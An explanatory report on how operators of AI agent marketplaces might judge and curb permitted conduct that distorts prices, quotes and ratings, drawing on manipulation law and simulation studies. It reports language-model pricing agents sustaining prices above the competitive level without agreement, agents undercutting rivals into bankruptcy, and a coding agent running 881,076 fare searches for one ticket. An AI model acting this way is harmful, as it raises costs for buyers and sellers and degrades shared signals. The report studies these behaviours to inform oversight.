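# When operators of AI agent marketplaces should intervene against permitted but distorting behaviour

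## Agent marketplaces and the signals their participants share

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as bidding or buying, on behalf of someone. It works in a loop, unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as planning how to make progress on a task, acting through the available tools, observing the outcome, and repeating. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal, a term that *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) uses for anyone who deploys an agent, whether a shopper, a firm or a platform.

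An agent marketplace is any platform on which AI agents acting for different principals trade, bid or negotiate, whether or not humans also take part. Its operator runs it, sets its rules and can admit, slow, suspend or remove participants. Some conduct is simple to deal with in principle because it breaks a law or a rule. Other conduct breaks neither but still makes prices, rankings or reputations less reliable for everyone else. Financial exchanges, electricity auctions and advertising platforms have all had to decide when to intervene against such conduct, and operators of agent marketplaces now have to decide too.

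The clearest example is the site that the crypto exchange OKX launched in June 2026, where agents hire other agents. According to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), builders list their agents with services and prices, and agents post work and look for another agent to do it. Agents pay in stablecoins (crypto tokens pegged to a currency), immediately for standard services and through escrow for complex jobs. Each agent has a single lasting identity that accumulates reputation from every job. *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that fifty early service firms took part in a private trial and that people can deploy an agent without an ordinary OKX account. Smaller sites such as ClawGig and ClawTasks offer something similar. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) compares them with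 gig platforms for people and finds them more fragile, because new agents can enter easily, the sites verify little, and most agents still have a short track record.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on real-world events, are much larger. Monthly trading on the two biggest, Polymarket and Kalshi, had reached nearly $24 billion by April 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026). *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* (Chepkova, 2026) reports, from a review of Polymarket's leaderboard, that many of the most profitable accounts appear to be automated. Some of those bots probably follow fixed rules and plan very little, but this makes little difference to the operator because their orders arrive in the same form as everyone else's.

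Shops and travel sites built for people also become agent marketplaces once enough customers send software to search them, even if their owners never decided to run one. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that customers bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which the platform lends out. Agents can also make payments themselves. A web standard called x402 lets them buy data and online services without an account or a card. *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that Coinbase, the exchange that created x402, counted more than 160 million agent payments on its Base network in June 2026.

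### Signals that everyone uses

Participants in all these places rely on information they did not produce. A shared signal is information that many participants rely on and none owns. A distortion is a change that makes such a signal a worse guide to what it is supposed to measure, or makes it more expensive to trade on.

Prices are the most familiar shared signal. If a Polymarket contract pays one dollar when an event happens and trades at 62 cents, readers take the event to have roughly a 62 per cent chance. A journalist can quote that figure for free. Traders paid for the research that moved the price to 62 cents, and they did so for profit, without considering the journalist. A trader whose profitable strategy happens to move the price away from the true odds has just as little reason to consider the journalist.

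An order book lists the offers to buy and sell waiting at each price. Someone with a large holding to sell reads it to judge how much the market will absorb. If another participant posts and withdraws hundreds of offers a minute, the book becomes less dependable for that seller. Where posting is free, the other participant bears none of the harm.

Rankings and ratings depend on people making an effort to help strangers. A customer who writes a careful review has already bought the service, so the benefit goes to later customers. Click counts rely instead on clicks reflecting human interest. Advertisers pay for views and clicks on that assumption, but Shahidi and colleagues point out that AI agents will also be able to "see" and click on advertisements. An agent comparing kettles may open every sponsored link to read the price. Its principal gets a better kettle, but the advertisers pay for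 the clicks, and the count becomes a poorer measure of what people like.

Economists call this kind of resource a commons, because anyone may use it and any user can degrade it. Ordinary participants have little reason to protect it. Suppose a strategy earns one trader $10 and costs each of the thousand others who use the same price 5 cents. The group loses $50 for the trader's $10 gain, but the trader would give up the full $10 by holding back, and each of the others loses too little to have much reason to object. A participant large enough to bear most of the damage itself would behave differently, but few are that large. Protecting the resource therefore falls to the operator, who can change the terms for everyone at once.

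### Three layers of permission

Conduct can be allowed in three senses. It may be lawful, it may comply with the terms that participants accept when they join the platform, or the software may let it through. Conduct is often allowed in one sense but not in another. eBay bans shopping agents, for instance, so using one there breaches its terms even though it may be lawful and technically easy. Software can also be stricter than the terms, as when an order form rejects a bid that the rulebook allows. In what follows, permitted behaviour is conduct that is allowed in all three senses. The fact that software lets conduct through is the weakest evidence that anybody meant to allow it, since often nobody had thought of the case.

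Conduct can pass all three and still do damage, and the freelance site Freelancer.com is a well-measured example. Employers there post small jobs, and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024. Before ChatGPT, a proposal plainly tailored to the job was a useful signal, because tailoring took effort and workers who made that effort were more likely to finish the job well. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26.

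In April 2023 Freelancer.com began offering paying members a tool that writes proposals with one click. Using it broke no platform rule, since the platform sold it, and employers could not see who had used it. Galdin and Silbert found that the average number of applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT's release to 63 after it. By the spring and summer of 2024, the value employers put on a more tailored proposal had fallen from $26 to about $15. Among proposals written with the platform's tool, the relation between effort and quality had reversed, so that workers who spent less time on an application sent text that scored as more tailored.

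The site's tool cannot account for all of the signal's decline. It wrote only 14 per cent of the later applications, and the data do not show how many workers used ChatGPT elsewhere. The tool is also not an agent in the sense given above, because a worker still has to pick the job and press the button, steps that an agent would remove. Galdin and Silbert estimated the damage by simulating the earlier market without any written signals. In the simulation, the ablest fifth of workers were hired 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often, while the total gain to workers and employers fell by only 1 per cent. The collapse of a signal can therefore do great harm to able workers while barely changing the total gain.

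Fraud and fake identities fall outside the question because the law or the platform's rules already forbid them. Fake identities include what security researchers call a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many to gain extra influence. Such conduct may be hard to detect, but an operator who detects it needs no new argument for acting. Permitted and forbidden conduct can look similar. For example, a firm may openly run fifty buying agents under its own name on a platform that sets no limit on numbers, but it is deceiving people if it passes those agents off as unrelated customers.

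### A freight marketplace

Truck freight is a good running example because firms in that trade ask for prices all day. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) explains that a shipper with goods to move usually keeps a ranked list of carriers, the firms with trucks, and offers each load to the first carrier, then to the next if the first is full. There is also a spot market, where prices tend to be higher than contract rates. According to the same paper, the first commercial agents that find carriers automatically were announced in 2026. Even without them, the volume of price requests is large. The American freight broker C.H. Robinson gets more than 11,000 emails asking for a truckload price on a single business day, according to Transport Topics' *Generative AI Driving Freight Brokerage Transformation*.

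Suppose an operator runs a marketplace where shippers' buying agents ask carriers for quotes. A person with one load to send might ask five carriers, but an agent asks all 200 on the platform, for each of the next 14 days, once for a full truck and once for a shared one. That makes 5,600 requests for one load, and the agent accepts at most one of the resulting quotes.

Working out an honest quote costs the carrier money, because a person or program has to check where the trucks will be, how many hours the drivers have left and whether there is a load to bring back. If each quote costs *c* and a share *a* of quotes succeed, carriers spend *c*/*a* on quoting for each load they win. At 50 cents a quote, that is $2.50 if one quote in five succeeds. If one in 5,600 succeeds, it is $2,800, which may well be more than the haul would pay.

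No carrier can keep that up. The easy responses are to quote carelessly, sending last month's rate from a table without checking anything, or to quote high, adding enough to cover the wasted quotes and the risk of being wrong. Either way, the quote becomes a worse guide to what the haul costs. The shipper who asked five carriers in earnest gets the same poor quotes as everyone else, because the carriers cannot tell which requests are serious. As quotes become less dependable, an agent has more reason to collect extra ones.

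None of the agents has done anything forbidden. No law requires a buyer to accept a quote, this marketplace's rules (written with human buyers in mind) don't limit how many quotes a buyer can request, and the request form works every time. Each agent is also shopping around, as buyers are supposed to do.

Airlines already face a version of this problem. They track the number of searches per ticket sold, known as the look-to-book ratio. Burke's *Look-to-book and the end of the old travel tech architecture* puts the ratio at 100 to 200 in the early years of online booking and 10,000 to 20,000 in mid-2026, and cites industry projections of up to 200,000 as agents spread. To save computing, airlines and booking sites reuse stored fares, which go out of date, so a traveller may click on a price and see it jump. Filip Filipov, the head of the flight-data company OAG, described to PhocusWire the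 case everyone in the business fears, in which a $100 ticket costs $200 in searches to sell. One supplier of airline software now identifies what it calls "garbage requests" and does not answer them, according to Travel Weekly's *NDC platform is working to optimize airfare searches*.

Burke works for OAG, which is promoting its own remedy, and describes the figures as rough estimates. *Look-to-Book* (2025), a study by the airlines' trade association, IATA, with 14 airlines, 11 technology providers and 8 sellers, supports the direction of these estimates. It found that rising search volumes were straining systems and raising costs. The parallel with freight is limited because most of the growth so far came from price-comparison sites and online travel agencies, before AI agents did much shopping. It is also limited because the airline evidence concerns careless quoting, in the form of stale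 fares, and does not show airlines raising fares to cover the cost of being searched.

### What AI agents change

The problem is older than AI agents, but agents remove limits that had restrained it, most of which nobody had designed. The strongest of these was effort. People get bored and stop looking, and an application or enquiry used to be informative partly because it took a person's time. Shahidi and colleagues observe that when such actions take almost no effort, it may be rational for each person to have an agent do them in bulk, even though part of their value was as signals. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) leaves open whether the resulting congestion could cancel the gains from easier search.

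Speed matters because operators have tended to rely on people to notice problems. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes agents transacting "at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight". If the freight agents send their 5,600 requests in a few minutes, and again overnight, carriers may have padded their quotes before anyone at the marketplace has read a complaint.

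Human buyers also differ from one another, so their mistakes vary, whereas buying agents mostly run on a handful of models. In the simulated freight market that Ezaki and colleagues built, agents sharing a model sent up to 76 per cent of the first day's requests to a single carrier, without any contact between them. A habit such as asking again every hour could appear in thousands of agents at once because their principals had chosen the same product. One principal can also copy an agent as often as it likes and leave the copies running.

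An agent may act on a scale that no principal asked for. Kiruba Shankar, the founder of an insurance-technology firm, wanted one airline ticket and had the coding agent Claude Code search the Etihad Airways site. Skift's *The High Cost of Infinite Search* reported that the agent pulled 881,076 fare options. Shankar described himself as "just a user who outsourced a job to AI to find the best option". A rule based on intent is hard to apply here, because Shankar meant to find a good fare and the volume of searching came from the agent's method.

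## Telling distortion from hard competition

Almost every trade moves the price a little, including trades that make it more accurate. An operator therefore cannot assume that a price movement is harmful or that a rival's loss proves misconduct. Economists and lawyers have proposed several tests for harmful trading, mostly for financial and commodity markets and mostly to define an offence.

### The artificial price

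The traditional test for manipulation in American commodity law depends on the idea of an artificial price. FIA (2019), a trade association for the futures industry, lists four things that a regulator must prove: the trader was able to influence the price, the trader intended to manipulate it, an artificial price existed, and the trader caused it. In the Indiana Farm Bureau case of 1982, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, specified that to meet the intent requirement, the accused must have aimed at a price that "did not reflect the legitimate forces of supply and demand".

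Nobody observes the price that legitimate forces would have produced. Each side's expert has to reconstruct it from other markets or other days, and they will choose different ones. Deciding which forces are legitimate also requires already knowing what counts as distortion. If carriers add $40 to every quote because buying agents flood them with requests, the $40 could be an artificial surcharge or the added cost of serving these customers.

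Regulators have rarely won under this test. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation*, by Ledgerwood and Carpenter, quotes CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton as saying in 2010 that the agency had successfully prosecuted one manipulation case in 35 years. When the CFTC pursued the trading firm DRW, it argued that intent to affect the price was enough. The law firm Covington (2016) reports that the court disagreed and required intent to cause an artificial price. The court also thought a jury could reasonably find no such intent, partly because DRW may have had a sound economic reason for pricing its contracts above comparable rates elsewhere. That defence is necessary because anyone who trades on research believes the current price is wrong and expects to move it.

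### Can anyone define manipulation without reading minds?

In 1991 Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that the law should abandon the concept of manipulation. Two people can place identical orders, one because she thinks the share is cheap and the other because he wants to push up its price. The trading record doesn't show which is which, so a court has to guess at purpose, and honest traders will hold back for fear that it guesses wrong. Fischel and Ross added that little would be lost by leaving such trading alone. A manipulator's buying drives the price up and his selling drives it down again, so he buys high and sells low, and the prospect of that loss deters him.

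Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018), in *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, offer an example that shows both the force of this argument and the gap in it. A share trades at $10.00 for sellers and $10.10 for buyers. Mani, who knows nothing special about the company, buys 1,000 shares a day for ten days. The dealers who stand ready to trade with all comers cannot tell whether he knows something, so they raise both quotes by 10 cents after each thousand. He pays $10.55 on average. If his sales then lowered the quotes by 10 cents per thousand, he would also receive $10.55 on average, and any fee would leave him with a loss. But if each thousand sold lowers the quotes by only 5 cents, he receives about $10.77 and makes roughly $2,250. (Fox and colleagues use a slightly lower average selling price and get $2,000.)

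The strategy is therefore profitable if a trader can predict that selling will move the price less than buying did. Fox and colleagues give three situations where that is possible. Dealers react more strongly to trades just before a company announces its earnings than just after. A cluster of stop-loss orders, which fire automatically when the price reaches a set level, can amplify the effect of the manipulator's buying. The order book may also be thin on one side, so that a modest purchase uses up the orders there.

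These situations also bear on the claim that only intent separates good trades from bad. Fox and colleagues concede that before an earnings announcement, a manipulator looks exactly like an investor whose research paid off, and they would punish him only on direct evidence such as an email. But a manipulator looking for stop-loss orders or a thin order book usually has to send small test orders first, and those are visible. Fox and colleagues would penalise a profitable round trip that follows such testing. As evidence that this pattern occurs, they cite the economist Adam Clark-Joseph, who found that eight high-speed traders in S&P 500 futures regularly lost money on small orders and at times made considerable sums on large ones. Dolgopolov, by contrast, presents exploratory trading as an illustration of how markets discover prices in *The Doctrinal Quandary of Manipulative Practices in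 Securities Markets*.

An earlier reply to Fischel and Ross, Thel's *$850,000 in Six Minutes* (1993), pointed out that a manipulator need not profit from the trades themselves. His example was the Mulheren case. Ivan Boesky and Carl Icahn wanted to sell 6.7 million shares of Gulf & Western back to the company, which had agreed to pay the market price at the time of the sale. John Mulheren's firm ordered 75,000 shares that morning, and the price rose from $44.75 to $45. Boesky and Icahn sold within minutes and received almost $1.7 million more than they would have at the earlier price, while Mulheren lost about $64,000. A jury concluded that he had bought the shares as a favour to Boesky, though an appeals court overturned his conviction. The case shows that having to "buy high, sell low" does not prevent manipulation once somebody has written the price into another contract, though, as Fox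 and colleagues note, it does not refute Fischel and Ross on a trader like Mani, who has no side deal.

Ledgerwood and Carpenter turn this pattern into a test based on what they call uneconomic trading. Under their test, a trader manipulates by intentionally losing money on unusual trades that help to set a price, in order to benefit other positions whose value depends on that price. They measure the losses against what the trader could have earned by trading sensibly. The test doesn't require an estimate of the true price, and it applies to small traders too, since anyone willing to lose money can find a counterparty. But the losses must form an unusual pattern, because people also lose money through haste or stupidity, and a badly designed AI agent might do so continually.

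### The two-part test

In *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation*, Kyle and Viswanathan (2008) start from two purposes of markets. Prices guide resources to where they are most useful, and trading lets people pass on risks they do not want to carry. Kyle and Viswanathan propose that conduct should count as illegal price manipulation only if the trader intends a scheme that both makes prices less accurate as signals and makes the market less liquid.

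Price accuracy is how close a market price is to the value or cost it should reflect. If *P* is the price and *V* the value, inaccuracy can be written as the mean squared gap between them:

*D* = average of (*P* − *V*)²

The variance of *P* − *V* is a common alternative, but it misses a price that is always too high by the same amount, and *D* does not. Liquidity is how cheaply and quickly one can trade without moving the price. A simple inverse measure is the price impact per unit traded:

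λ = change in *P* ÷ number of units traded

A higher *D* means a less accurate price, and a higher λ means a less liquid market.

A small example shows why Kyle and Viswanathan require both harms. A contract is equally likely to turn out to be worth $90 or $110. Some traders know which, and the rest buy or sell at random. The dealer, who cannot tell the two groups apart, trades one contract at a time and sets prices to break even. If a share *m* of traders is informed, the probability that the contract is worth $110, given an order to buy, is (1 + *m*)/2. The dealer must therefore charge a buyer 100 + 10*m* dollars, and for the same reason can pay a seller only 100 − 10*m* dollars.

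| Share of informed traders | Dealer sells at / buys at | λ for one contract | *D* after one trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 / $100 | $0 | 100 |
| One in five | $102 / $98 | $2 | 96 |
| One in two | $105 / $95 | $5 | 75 |

Informed traders make the price more accurate but the market less liquid, and uninformed traders do the reverse. In the middle row, an uninformed trader's purchase moves the price to $102, which leaves an average squared gap of 104, slightly worse than the 100 before anyone traded. But if more uninformed traders arrive and the informed share falls to one in six, λ falls from $2 to about $1.67. Each kind of trader improves one quantity and harms the other, so a rule against harming just one of them would prohibit one kind of ordinary trading.

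Mani's scheme worsens both. Over his twenty days of trading, the midpoint between the quotes is between 10 cents and a dollar away from its starting level, and the typical error (the square root of *D*) is 68 cents. The dealers lose the $2,250 that he gains. If they expect this to happen regularly, and their other customers trade 90,000 shares over the same period, they need another 2.5 cents a share to break even. They therefore widen the gap between their quotes from 10 cents to 15 for everyone who trades with them.

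Kyle and Viswanathan (2009), in a talk with the same title, applied this standard to familiar trading strategies. They counted as manipulation both squeezes, in which a trader gains control of supply that others must buy, and fake trades that make a market look deeper than it is. They did not count hedging, research-based speculation or bluffing. They also excluded "fishing for stops", the hunt for stop-loss orders that Fox and colleagues would penalise when it follows test orders, on the grounds that such trading can smooth liquidity across time and price levels.

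Fox and colleagues object that the two-part test is too narrow, because a strategy that improves one quantity slightly and damages the other badly can never count as manipulation. Their own analysis of Mulheren-style trading raises another difficulty. Dealers do not lose to a trader who buys for the sake of a side deal, since his orders are no more dangerous to them than any uninformed customer's. The market therefore stays liquid, and the price soon recovers. Fox and colleagues would still ban the practice, even though the main damage is to people who write market prices into contracts.

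They replace the two-part test with four questions, all of which must be answered yes. Is the strategy distinguishable in principle from acceptable trading, and does it cause social harm? Does it fit the ordinary meaning of "manipulation"? Can it be profitable often enough to matter? Is there a workable ban whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including the useful trades it would deter? These questions cover more cases than Kyle and Viswanathan's test but give a less definite answer in each, because someone has to estimate the ban's benefits and drawbacks.

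### Four hard cases

Suppose an agent reads public announcements faster than anyone else. News arrives that a contract trading at $100 is worth $110, and the agent buys before dealers correct their quotes, which they would have done within a second. The trade improves accuracy and harms liquidity, so it is not manipulation under the two-part test, however small the improvement or large the harm. But the agent has removed at most one second of a $10 error, which lowers *D* by about 0.004 when averaged over a trading day of six and a half hours, while dealers who fear such agents keep their quotes wide all day. Fox and colleagues conclude that trading on fundamental research is socially desirable and that racing to trade on announcements is not. An operator needs to distinguish the two, and the two-part test cannot do this because it does not weigh accuracy against liquidity. Data on prices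 and volumes may not be enough either. *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices* (Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, 2026) shows that traders can spend too much on information, and that in general no policy based only on prices and individual trading volumes can correct both that spending and the trading that follows.

A large honest order is an easier case. Suppose a pension fund's agent must sell a big holding by Friday to pay its members. The sale may push the price below the contract's value for a while, which raises *D*. Kyle and Viswanathan regard such selling as benign, even when the seller is big enough to move the market, because it gives others an opportunity to trade. In a thin market, though, one order can empty the book and leave both measures worse for an hour. Only the fund's lack of bad intent then keeps the sale from counting as manipulation. That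 is the right result for a court, but it does little to help an operator decide whether to intervene.

Tacit collusion means sellers hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Suppose a haul costs every carrier $1,000 and their pricing agents have all learned to quote $1,200. The gap never changes, so the variance of *P* − *V* is zero, but *D* is 40,000 if *V* is the cost. If *V* is instead next week's bill, which a shipper may want to predict, $1,200 is accurate. Kyle and Viswanathan take accuracy to mean how well prices guide resources, and they note that prices in a squeeze may forecast the squeeze correctly and still send resources to the wrong places. By that standard the collusive price is inaccurate. It doesn't reduce liquidity, though, since a second shipper can also book at once for $1,200, so the conduct is not manipulation under their test.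 They treat the routine use of market power as benign for their purposes, although they count taking a power station offline for "maintenance" to raise prices as an illegal distortion. Their test was built for a different problem, so an operator worried about collusion needs to measure prices against costs.

The last case is the buying agent that sends 5,600 quote requests for one load. It has made no trade, so λ as written has no value, and the nearest substitute is what it costs a shipper to reach a deal. If careful quotes had a typical error of $20, *D* would be 400. If carriers then switched to last month's rates, with a typical error of $100, and added $50 to cover wasted work, *D* would rise to 100² + 50², or 12,500. Reaching a deal would also cost more, because shippers would pay the extra $50 and have to collect more quotes to find a sound one. Both harms are present, but the conduct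 still falls outside the definition because the agent's principal wanted a cheap haul and had no scheme to damage anything. A shipper who sent the same requests to spoil the quotes its rivals receive would fall inside it.

### Ratings and rankings

Ratings have no λ, but *D* still applies once somebody decides what the rating should measure. Suppose it should measure the share of an agent's jobs that go well. An agent completes 100 jobs, 80 of them well, and one customer in five leaves a review. The agent gets 16 good reviews and 4 bad ones, so its score is 80 per cent, which is correct. Now the agent asks for a review only after jobs that went well, and half of those customers respond. It gets 40 good reviews and the same 4 bad ones, which raises its score to 91 per cent. Every review is genuine, and the practice is permitted unless the platform has a rule about whom to ask.

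For a ranking, the order of the agents matters more than the error in each score. If a weaker agent, which does 60 jobs in 100 well, solicits reviews in the same way, its score is 79 per cent. Both scores are then inflated, but the better agent still ranks first. If only the weaker agent solicits reviews, the scores are 79 and 80, and a little more prompting would put the weaker agent first. The share of agent pairs in the wrong order is therefore a better measure for rankings.

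Ratings are also easier to distort than most prices. *Benchmark Manipulation* (Verstein, 2015) explains that a financial benchmark is vulnerable because it summarises a large market from a small slice of it. Exchange-rate benchmarks, for instance, reflected two minutes of trades on a single venue, so a trader could buy aggressively there and sell elsewhere. Kyle and Viswanathan leave such conduct out of their definition because its effects are not market-wide, but Verstein replies that this limited reach is what makes it practical. A new agent's rating may rest on a much smaller slice, just a handful of reviews. But while nobody ever learns the true value of most shares, an operator can often check a rating against what happened next, such as whether a job was finished.

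### A lower bar for slowing things down

Kyle and Viswanathan's definition is strict because it defines an offence, and the consequences for the accused are severe. An operator that delays an agent's requests by a few seconds accuses nobody, so it doesn't need to show a scheme. In the freight case, that requirement would be the only thing preventing carriers from getting some relief. Legal scholars have also come to doubt that liability can rest so heavily on intent. In *Legitimate Yet Manipulative* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019), Gina-Gail Fletcher calls intent an incomplete basis for liability and would also require proof of harm to the market. For a mild measure, an operator could require proof of harm without proof of intent.

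Dropping the requirement that both harms be present is riskier. A rule that allowed intervention whenever either quantity worsened would catch every well-informed trader, because λ rises with each one who arrives, as shown in the table above. The rule would therefore slow down the participants who do most to keep prices accurate. An operator that acts on a single harm has to estimate the benefit of the conduct too, for example by asking how long the price would have stayed wrong without it.

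Fox and colleagues' fourth question can be adapted here, because the harm done by a mistaken ban depends on how severe the ban is. A few seconds' delay does almost no harm to an honest shipper, so evidence that quotes have drifted away from the cost of completed hauls, and that one agent sends thousands of requests per booking, could be enough to justify it. Expelling the same shipper for manipulation would require evidence of its intent.

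## How permitted agent behaviour degrades prices and rankings

An operator that acts on harm without proof of intent has to know how permitted conduct produces that harm. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who put AI agents into simulated markets and tracked prices and purchases. In some of these markets, the sellers' agents hold prices well above the competitive level, but in others they cut prices until most sellers go bankrupt.

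### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Tacit collusion can arise when sellers compete repeatedly and can see each other's past prices. Each would sell more today by undercutting the others, but if they cut their prices too, all of them earn less later. Sellers that expect this response don't undercut, so prices stay high.

Many of the experiments use the same pricing game. Two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 to make, and a seller that cuts its price wins some of its rival's customers but not all of them. If each seller sets the price that suits it best given the other's, both charge about $1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge about $1.92. At that price each seller earns about $34 a period for every 100 potential customers. A seller that cuts to $1.66 earns $41 while the other stays at $1.92, but if both then fall back to the competitive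 price, each earns $22. Undercutting therefore gains a seller about $7 once and loses it about $11 in every period that the price war lasts.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that software can learn by itself to sustain high prices in this game. Their sellers used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation, usually picks the best entry and sometimes tries another. The programs learned to answer a price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several periods, according to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Stephanie Assad and colleagues later studied real prices at German petrol stations and found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them, according to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues,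 2025). Tacit collusion would produce that pattern, since a station cannot keep its price high while a neighbour undercuts it.

Sceptics doubted that Q-learning would matter much in practice, because it needs a long and costly training period and competitors can exploit it. Language models need no such training. Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set the price for each of two sellers. Each agent received plain-language instructions to maximise long-run profit, along with the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and its own earlier notes. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

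Fish and colleagues ran the game 21 times with each of two versions of the brief, with 300 periods in each run. Prices ended above the competitive level under both. The version that repeated that profit came first brought total profits close to a monopolist's. Prices were clearly lower under the other version, which pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. A seller could easily choose the wording that led to higher prices without considering its competitors. The main runs date from 2023 and 2024, but high prices also appeared in a later check with GPT-5.2.

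To find out why prices stayed up, Fish and colleagues rewound their runs to an early period and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence advising it to avoid a price war. The agent then charged more than in the original run, by about 5 per cent of the monopolist's markup. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered prices by about as much. An agent's notes about price wars therefore affect its prices, but only slightly.

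In most of these markets, the sellers were two copies of one model with the same instructions, but real sellers differ more. Keppo and colleagues used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied one feature of the sellers at a time. In their experiments, a "patient" agent aims for long-term profit.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one that cares only about current profit | 10% |
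| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Collusion also depended heavily on the number of sellers, so on the freight marketplace with its 200 carriers, high prices of this kind are most likely on routes that only two or three carriers serve.

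Prices also depend on how a seller connects its model to the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a harsher game with identical products, in which the cheapest seller takes every customer and most standard learning programs end up pricing near cost. Language-model agents still kept prices high if they set a price every period after reading the raw price history, including the rival's prices. Other agents saw only summaries and updated every 25 periods, each time giving the system a set of probabilities from which it drew each price. When these agents faced copies of themselves, prices moved towards the competitive level. An auditor who checked only the model and its prompt would miss this difference in setup.

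### Whether anybody punishes a price cut

High prices can also persist when no one would retaliate against a cut, because the sellers may be following a bad pricing rule. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) devised a test to distinguish this case from one in which the threat of retaliation keeps prices high. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10 per cent for one period, and compared the other seller's next price in the two versions. If both had been charging $1.81, a rival that fully matched the cut would drop to $1.63. A seller interested only in today's profit would follow by roughly 30 to 45 per cent of the cut, so Tran and Yu looked for a stronger response than that. They also checked whether the cut was still profitable for the seller that made it.

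One test for collusion is whether a seller punishes a rival's price cut. Q-learners did, responding with cuts 1.3 times as large. Of nine language models that Tran and Yu prompted to set prices, only GPT-5.2 did. It matched the cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not reliably above the competitive level. Several other models wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated. Many of their high prices came from rules of thumb that ignored the market. For instance, when Tran and Yu expressed all the amounts in a currency unit ten times smaller, several models failed to scale their prices to match.

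These results weaken one part of the earlier evidence. Fish and colleagues observed that a seller's price tends to follow its rival's previous price, which is consistent with reward and punishment. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent instructed to care only about the current period, and such an agent has no reason to punish anyone. But they did not test GPT-4, so the original agents may still have been punishing each other. The experiment with replaced notes also doesn't depend on this pattern.

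Agents that overcharge buyers equally can pose different problems for the operator. Tran and Yu trained one small model against a rival that copied its last price and another against a rival that kept undercutting it. When each model was paired with a copy of itself, both charged about twice their cost and earned the same profits. The first ignored price cuts, so a newcomer could undercut it and keep the customers it won. The second usually matched price cuts, but this made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs. An operator could not have told the two pairs apart from their price records, because neither pair ever cut its price.

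### Undercutting until sellers fail

Agents can also push prices too low. When buyers compare several offers and take the cheapest, a seller slightly above the lowest price sells little, so its agent cuts its price. The others cut too, and some go below what the goods cost them. These sellers lose money on every sale until they run out of cash and leave. The survivor then has nobody to undercut it and can raise its price far above cost.

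*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates this in a market called "The Crash". Five firms run by the same model sell one product for 365 simulated days. About 30 customers arrive each day, and each looks at a few randomly chosen firms and buys from the cheapest. Each firm starts with $500, pays $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads, and leaves for good if its cash falls below zero.

When each customer compared three firms, 87 per cent of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67 per cent of those run by GPT 5.4 went bankrupt. Final prices in these markets averaged about three and a half times cost. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt, and they charged slightly less than twice cost. The rules were the same for all three models, so the bankruptcies depended on the model as well as on the market.

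Letting customers see more firms made collapse harder to prevent. Karten and colleagues replaced some or all of the firms with "stabilising" ones, whose instructions forbid them to sell below cost. Three stabilising firms out of five kept bankruptcies at 20 per cent or less when each customer saw a single firm. But when each customer saw all five, more than 65 per cent of firms failed with every model, even if all five were stabilising. They had more success with a small model trained to keep the market stable. When firms run by this model were present, 68 per cent of the ordinary competitors survived, up from none before the training.

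Firms with orders not to sell below cost fail surprisingly often. Some may have disobeyed, but the simulation's rules could also explain the failures. If every customer sees every price, the cheapest firm gets all the sales, while the rest still pay their overheads and a daily tax of 5 per cent on their cash. A firm that sold nothing would use up its $500 in 51 days, however sensible its prices. Real firms face no such tax, so the simulation probably exaggerates how fast careful sellers fail.

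Each combination of settings also has only three runs, or fifteen firms, and firms in the same run depend on one another. With customers comparing three firms, GPT 5.4's bankruptcy rate was 67 per cent without stabilising firms and above 80 per cent with three. Stabilising firms have no obvious way to do harm, so that difference may well be chance. The gap between Gemini's 87 per cent and Sonnet's zero is much less likely to be chance.

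Karten and colleagues describe the crash as the opposite of the collusion found in earlier work. The experiments' designs differ enough to explain this. Fish and colleagues had two sellers, customers who switched sellers gradually and agents that read 100 periods of history, while "The Crash" has five sellers, customers who take the cheapest offer they see and agents that read three days of history. Collusion also almost disappeared with five sellers in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues. A freight agent that asks all 200 carriers for a quote is an extreme case of a buyer who compares sellers. Such buyers should make collusion harder, but they may make ruinous undercutting more likely, and an operator that watches only for high prices would notice the undercutting too late.

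### Traders who hold back what they know

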